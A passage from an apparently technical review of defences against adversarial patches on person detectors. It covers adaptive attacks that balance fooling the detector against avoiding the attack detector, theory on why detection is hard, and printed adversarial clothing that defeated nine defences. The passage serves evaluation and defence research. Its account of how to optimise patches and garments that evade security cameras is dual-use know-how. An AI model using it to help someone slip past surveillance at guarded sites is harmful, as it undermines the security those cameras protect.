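On clean photographs of people, locators trained on patches barely lowered AP in the benchmark, and adversarial training with PBCAT lowered it only from 96.2% to 95.4% on INRIA. The loss was larger on a harder test that used the 80 classes of COCO and a stricter score that also rewards accurate boxes. There, adversarial training with ASD reduced mean AP from 37.4% to 34.9%.

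PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than training on faint noise alone. This excludes the time needed to adversarially train the detector's feature-extracting network on ImageNet beforehand. *PBCAT* left out YOLO models because no adversarially trained feature extractor was available for them. Zhang and colleagues later put an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into YOLOv8, but the detector's AP on clean INRIA images was only 66.3%, compared with 96.0% for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. A separate patch locator such as SAC avoids this problem because it can work with an existing object detector.

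After training, a hardened model runs as fast as an ordinary one. A locator adds running time to every image, and the full version of ASD raised the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

### Unseen attacks

Adversarial training has the clearest advantage on adversarial textures. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on videos of people in printed adversarial clothes. The clothes were made to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, so the test was non-adaptive. The AP under AdvTexture and AdvCaT was 13.0% and 4.6% with NAPGuard, 60.8% and 5.9% with SAC, and 80.4% and 92.9% with Jedi. A model adversarially trained on faint noise scored 99.0% and 100%, although its training included no adversarial patches or textures. The non-adaptive test is much easier than adaptive attacks, under which the same model scored 29.1% and 39.6%.

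For ordinary patches, the advantage is less certain. In non-adaptive tests on INRIA, PBCAT had an AP of 90.9% under T-SEA and 86.3% under a naturalistic attack. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard and NutNet averaged 85.8% and 84.0% with the same object detector. The two evaluations used different photographs and attacks, so the gap of a few points may not mean much.

### Whether anyone is warned

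When a man wears an adversarial patch, a hardened object detector draws a box around him but does not report the patch. That is enough for a moving car, but at a guarded gate the guard should learn of the attempt. ASD produces a map of suspicious regions, but it also blurs harmless shirts with bold patterns. Zhang and colleagues accept this because the object detector can usually recognise a person without the pattern. However, an alarm based on the map would probably go off too often.

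A locator trained on patches could detect the patch while an adversarially trained object detector finds the person. When Zhang and colleagues combined NAPGuard with adversarial training, the AP under an adaptive AdvPatch attack was 82.1%, compared with 47.0% for NAPGuard alone and 55.5% for adversarial training alone. Under AdvTexture, adding NAPGuard gave no benefit. These scores measure only person detection. The attacker also tried to hide the patch from NAPGuard, but the test did not measure how often that worked.

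## Attacks designed against the detector

To evade a camera protected by an attack detector, a person needs a patch that hides them from the object detector without triggering the attack detector. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about the defence can optimise a patch for both goals. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to defeat defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests.

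### Two goals in one objective

To test a defence this way, an evaluator combines the two goals into one number for the optimisation to minimise:

L(p) = L_fool(p) + α L_flag(p)

Here p is the patch. L_fool is high when the object detector still finds the person, L_flag is high when the attack detector gives the patch a high suspicion score, and α sets the balance between the two losses. Metzen and colleagues used their weight σ in the same way for noise.

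The balance matters because neither score has to reach zero. Suppose both detectors have a threshold of 0.5, and the evaluator compares three patches.

| Patch | Confidence in a person | Suspicion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | Person hidden, patch flagged |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | Person found, patch not flagged |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | Person hidden, patch not flagged |

With α = 1, the totals for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.8, so the search selects B. With α = 0.5, they are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.60, so it selects A. Both attacks fail, and the evaluator might conclude that the defence is sound. But C defeats the defence, and the search selects C only when α is between 0.6 and about 0.67.

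### Ten detection methods broken in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first does not know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

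Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods with a stronger attack than the original papers had used. That alone made six of them do much worse than reported when the attacker didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against an attacker who fully understood the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by how far the attacker had to move an image from the original, calculated as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On MNIST, the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of attacks by the unaware attacker. The informed attacker succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who could study only a similar model, trained on the other half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time. The informed attacker also evaded the basic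 attack detector of Metzen and colleagues by changing images 34% more, which was still too little to see.

Some detection methods had relied on quirks of the dataset. One looked for unusual values in the directions along which MNIST images vary least. It worked because the border of a real MNIST image is almost always black, while attacks leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and original images. Another method compared an image's internal features with those of training images, much as an OOD score does. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

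The most resistant method ran the classifier repeatedly, each time switching off random parts of the network, and flagged images whose predictions varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of it. It still detected 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack, but Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to their own objective, whose terms differed too much in scale for the search to balance them. They replaced it with one that required the attack to work on many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though a person still could not see them.

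### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to classifying the attacked input correctly than it seems.

Take a classifier that may also reject images. It is robust at distance d on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within distance d, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr uses it to build a second classifier that gives the correct label for every altered version within d/2. With d = 8, the construction works as follows:

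1. Run the original system on the received image, which an attacker may have moved by up to 4. If the system gives a label, return it.
2. If the system rejects the image, search all images within distance 4 of it for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the system's label for the accepted image.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign by a distance of 4. If the system gives a label in step 1, the label must be "stop", because the received image is within 8 of the clean one. If the system rejects the image, the search in step 2 must find an image, because the system accepts the clean photograph, which is within 4 of the received image.

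The search may find some other image first. That image is at most 4 from the received image, which is at most 4 from the clean one, so by the triangle inequality the image found is at most 8 from the clean one. The system never gives a wrong label within that range. Since the system accepted this image, it must have labeled it "stop".

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work similarly, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

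The search makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may shift by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9^3072 candidates to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at d/2 can be turned into an equally impractical detector robust at d. That detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within d/2 of it.

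### A plausibility check for strong claims

A claim to detect attacks at distance 8 therefore implies a claim to classify correctly at distance 4. The second claim is easier to judge because researchers have studied robust classification for longer and know better what is achievable.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a slow classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector on CIFAR-10 had a 20% false positive rate, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of clean images. Even if these errors never overlap, it handles at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of images correctly at a distance of 4, while the best classifier reached 10% at a distance of 2. For the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues, also among the 14, the reported results implied 98% accuracy on MNIST under conditions where the best classifier reached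 94%.

Such claims could still be true despite the proof, since a slow robust classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The simpler explanation for the claims is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of them. Results for certified defences, whose robustness figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was robust on 39% of images at a limit of 4 per pixel, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at a limit of 8.

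### What the proof needs before it covers patches

The argument depends on the triangle inequality, which patch size does not satisfy. Suppose an attacker adds a 50-pixel patch to the top left corner of a 224 by 224 pixel image, then another to the bottom right. Each step changes a square 50 pixels wide, but the smallest square that covers both changes is 224 pixels wide, more than the combined 100. A detector that handles any single 50-pixel patch may therefore fail on the images that the search in step 2 would visit.

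Tramèr leaves the case of patches open. One possible way to extend the construction to patches is to define the distance between two images as the smallest number of 50-pixel squares that cover every pixel where they differ. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality because applying one patch and then another changes pixels within at most two squares. The construction then turns a system that either labels an image correctly or rejects it under any two patches into a slow classifier that labels correctly under any one patch.

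A claim to detect a single patch does not cover distance two, so the check cannot be used on it. The evidence for patches therefore has to come mainly from attacks.

### Adaptive tests of patch defences

Zheng and colleagues attacked the defences in their benchmark with full knowledge of how each one works. Their attacks easily bypassed SAC, although Liu and colleagues had trained its segmenter on new attacks against the segmenter itself. Smoother patches bypassed LGS, which looks for abrupt changes in brightness. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, whose image generator is partly random.

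Zmask and Jedi were relatively robust. Zmask detects unusually strong activations and Jedi detects high entropy, and a patch that avoids producing either tends to lose much of its effect. Among the defences that locate or outline patches, only PAD was largely unaffected.

NAPGuard shows why testing detectors against adaptive attacks matters. Its developers did not run such tests, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on ASD, and it helped little against these attacks despite its high benchmark score.

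### Is PAD robust or only hard to attack?

PAD may have resisted the attack because no patch can both hide a person and evade PAD, or because such patches exist but the attack had no good way to search for them.

*PAD* (2024) describes a defence that computes two heat maps of an image. One marks regions whose content is independent of their surroundings, and the other marks regions whose texture differs from their surroundings. Segment Anything, a general-purpose model, outlines every region in the image, and PAD blacks out each region that overlaps the hot area by more than a threshold.

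That last step is a yes-or-no decision. If the threshold is 0.5 and a patch overlaps the hot area by 0.62, a small change to the patch might lower the overlap to 0.61, but PAD would still black it out. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attacker can't use it to find changes that would lower the overlap to 0.49 and get the patch past PAD.

Defences of this kind have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) retested several of them under the attack limits their developers had set, and found that the original evaluations were inadequate and the security claims were wrong.

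Evaluators can work around a step in a defence that has no gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the usual method, which runs the defence normally but replaces that step with a simple approximation when computing gradients. Evaluators often assume that the step leaves the image unchanged. This would work badly for PAD, which blacks out the region the attacker controls, but a smooth version of PAD's threshold might work. Xu and colleagues used a smooth approximation of this kind for PatchZero's mask.

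An evaluator can also attack PAD without gradients by trying many patches and keeping the best. But PAD takes 32 seconds per image, so testing 5,000 patches on 20 photographs each would take 37 days on one machine. An attacker with many machines, or with a faster imitation of PAD to test patches on, would be less constrained.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to the complexity of Segment Anything and to PAD's reliance on differences in meaning, which together make the gradients hard to optimise. This explanation suggests that the attack may have failed because of that difficulty rather than because PAD is robust. Some of the resistance may still be genuine, because a patch on a shirt differs from the cloth around it, and blending in limits the attacker's choice of patterns. But the result shows only that one kind of attack failed, and PAD should not count as robust until attacks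 using approximated gradients and gradient-free searches have failed too.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Most tests use a fixed patch size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varies the size in a test of feature norm clipping as a defence.

With a patch whose side was a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, clipping kept the AP of Faster R-CNN above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. As the patch was enlarged to as much as 1.5 times its original width, the clipped detector's AP stayed above 60% against non-adaptive patches. Against adaptive patches it dropped quickly, and at the largest size the clipped detector did no better than the undefended one.

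For a person whose box has a diagonal of 200 pixels, this means a patch 60 pixels wide instead of 40, with 2.25 times the area. Clipping limits the strength of each activation but not how many positions the patch covers, so a larger area can probably compensate for weaker activations. The patch's resolution was 300 by 300 pixels at every size, so a larger patch gave the attacker no extra values to adjust, and the gain must have come from the area.

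A large board is awkward to carry, but clothes cover most of the body without looking strange. Zhang and colleagues optimised patterns on a three-dimensional model of a person, printed them on fabric and had the fabric made into shirts and trousers. Of the four sets they made, one targeted an undefended Faster R-CNN, one targeted a version adversarially trained on faint noise, one targeted a version protected by norm clipping, and the fourth targeted all three versions together.

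Two people wore each set and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if the object detector drew no correct box with a confidence above 0.5 around the person. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. Three of the defences are new here: IDBD looks for high entropy and abrupt changes, UDF adds a trained frame around the image, and APE clips unusual features in suspicious regions.

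| Defence | Clothes against undefended model | Against adversarial training | Against norm clipping | Against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 69.5 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 13.3 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 96.9 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 94.5 |
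| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| Norm clipping | 95.3 | 46.9 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

The fourth set defeated all nine defences, with a success rate of at least 64.84%. Seven of the defences were not used to design the set, so the attacker did not need to know which defence the camera used.

Adversarial training shows how misleading a non-adaptive test can be. With this defense, the attack succeeded 5.5% of the time when the clothes targeted the undefended model and 76.6% of the time when they targeted the adversarially trained one. SAC and NAPGuard match the undefended detector exactly in every column, so they apparently never changed an outcome. Both were trained to find patches of limited size and may not detect a pattern that covers the whole body.

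The percentages are all consistent with counts out of 128 frames, so differences of a few points mean little. Most defences did best when the person stood side-on, which shows the camera less of the pattern, and the attack's success rate generally fell as the person moved away. From the front, though, it was above 80% against every defence. The test did not include PBCAT or the combination of ASD with adversarial training, both of which had resisted adaptive texture attacks better.

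### Retraining on a known patch

A defender who captures a patch can add it to the training data. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, tested how long that helps. They studied vision-language models adapted to infrared cameras and built a patch of curved cold lines that a person can wear under a jacket. The patch caused the version of CLIP used for the defence tests to give 94.33% of images of people another label, such as "zebra" or "giraffe".

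They then retrained the classifier on correctly labelled images of people carrying randomly transformed copies of the patch. The original patch's success rate fell to 15.33%, but a new patch optimised against the retrained classifier succeeded 78.00% of the time, so retraining had mostly made the classifier robust to one family of patterns.

The attacker in this study could not use the model's gradients but could see the features the model computed for each image. It searched by altering a population of candidate patches and keeping the better ones. The search was easier because a few dozen numbers describe the whole pattern of lines. This is indirect evidence about PAD, because it shows that an attack can adapt to a defended model without gradients.

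Hu and colleagues also tried repairing the image, which cut the success rate to 45.33%, or to 24.67% when the repair method was given the patch's location. They tested the repairs only on the original patch, so these figures can be compared with the 15.33% but not the 78.00%. The adaptive test was digital and covered only one round of retraining. Further rounds might have made the attacker's work harder.

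### Training the detector on attacks against itself

A defender can prepare for adaptive attacks by generating them during training. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), Lapid and colleagues craft images that fool the classifier and the attack detector at once, then train the attack detector on them. This extends the dynamic training of Metzen and colleagues.

Such training clearly improves on training with stored attacks, but the results for SAC and *Learning to Verify* show that it does not fully solve the problem. The training attacks have to resemble later attacks in size and style as well as objective.

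Tramèr's theorem suggests that, at least for noise, robust detection at one distance is about as hard as robust classification at half that distance. If so, hardening the attack detector cannot be an easy substitute for hardening the classifier.

### Randomness

Random choices inside a defence prevent the attacker from knowing exactly what the model will receive. According to *DiffPAD* (2024), a defence that repairs patched regions with an image generator, using more generation steps helps against adaptive attacks because it adds randomness. Randomness was also the most effective of the ten ideas Carlini and Wagner tested.

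Randomness in the detector makes attacks harder, but much of its apparent benefit can come from weak tests. An attack optimised for one random draw fails on the next, which looks like robustness, but an attack optimised for the average over many draws often succeeds. Patch attackers already average over random angles, lighting and backgrounds, so randomness may hinder them less than it hinders someone who adds noise to a single image.

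### Signals that are costly to suppress

A more promising approach is to detect a property the patch needs to work. If a patch relies on strong activations, for example, an attacker can hide them only by weakening the attack.

*SpaNN* and *DisPatch* (2025) both report that patches became less effective when they were optimised to evade the defence. In *DisPatch*, an ordinary patch reduced the AP of an undefended YOLOv3 to 49.8%, while a patch trained with an added evasion term reduced it only to 76.1%. With the defence in place, AP was above 90%.

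The DisPatch result may overstate the trade-off. The evaluators tested α only at 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. The attack had already lost most of its strength at 0.5, so a value between 0 and 0.5 might have produced a patch that was both strong and hard to notice.

The trade-off also depends on patch size. Norm clipping targets the strong activations that a patch seems to need, but it still failed once the patch was 50% wider. Jedi did relatively well in the tests of Zheng and colleagues, but 87.5% of attacks succeeded against it when the pattern covered a whole outfit, even though the clothes had not been optimised against Jedi. A signal that attackers can't suppress without weakening the attack can protect a system against patches up to a certain size, which the defender should report.

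### Attackers with less than full knowledge

A real attacker seldom has a camera's source code, so tests that give the attacker every detail of the defence may seem unfair. Attacks do tend to be less successful without such knowledge. Hu and colleagues' infrared patch succeeded 94.33% of the time on the version of CLIP it was optimised on, but 14.5%, 51.2% and 14.0% of the time on three other models. Nearly all of the published black-box attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars also failed.

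However, attackers can often make up for the knowledge they lack. Carlini and Wagner needed only a similar model trained on other data, and the makers of the adversarial clothes needed only three versions of Faster R-CNN. In *SpaNN*, patches optimised to evade one defence also evaded others. They lowered the detection rates of Jedi and Themis much more than the papers on those defences had reported for informed attackers.

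An attacker who can query the system learns still more. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only an object detector's output scores. The attack suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases, with a median patch area of 8.3%. It makes a new patch for each image, which is easier than making one that works everywhere. Still, anyone who buys a camera or a car can run as many trials on it as they like. Secrecy is a useful extra obstacle, but a defender cannot measure how long it will last.

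### What a sound adaptive test includes

The attack should target the complete system, including the object detector, the attack detector, its threshold and any repair step. It succeeds only if it achieves the attacker's goal without raising an alarm, so a patch that evades detection but no longer hides anyone has failed. A lower detection rate therefore does not necessarily mean a more successful attack. In *SpaNN*, the detection rate for ObjectSeeker, which masks parts of the image regardless of what they contain, fell under the adaptive attack partly because weaker patches gave it less to detect.

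The evaluator should try many balances between the two goals, with α ranging from well below 1 to well above 1, and run each attack until it stops improving. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed. If the defence contains hard thresholds, the evaluator should also use approximated gradients and a gradient-free search. If the defence is randomised, the attack should average over many random draws. The evaluator has to optimise a new patch after any retraining, as Hu and colleagues did.

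When an attack fails, the evaluator needs to check that the attack itself works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes altering the defended model slightly so that a successful attack is certain to exist, then running the same attack on the altered model. If the attack fails there too, it was too weak for its failure on the original model to be evidence of robustness. For a patch defence, the evaluator could plant a small weakness that some patch of the permitted size can exploit. This check would be especially useful for PAD, since it would help to show whether an attack failed because the defence is robust or because the search got stuck.

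The patches should vary in size, up to clothing that covers the body, and the evaluator should print the strongest ones because testing on rendered images is not enough. Against the fourth set of clothes, for example, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences in the digital test but only the fifth-lowest attack success rate on camera.

The false alarm rate has to stay fixed, or a defence can look robust by flagging everything. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean images raise an alarm. They also ask researchers to publish their code so that others can attack the defence. They could not get the code for seven of the ten methods they tested, even after writing to the authors, and had to rebuild those defences before they could break them.
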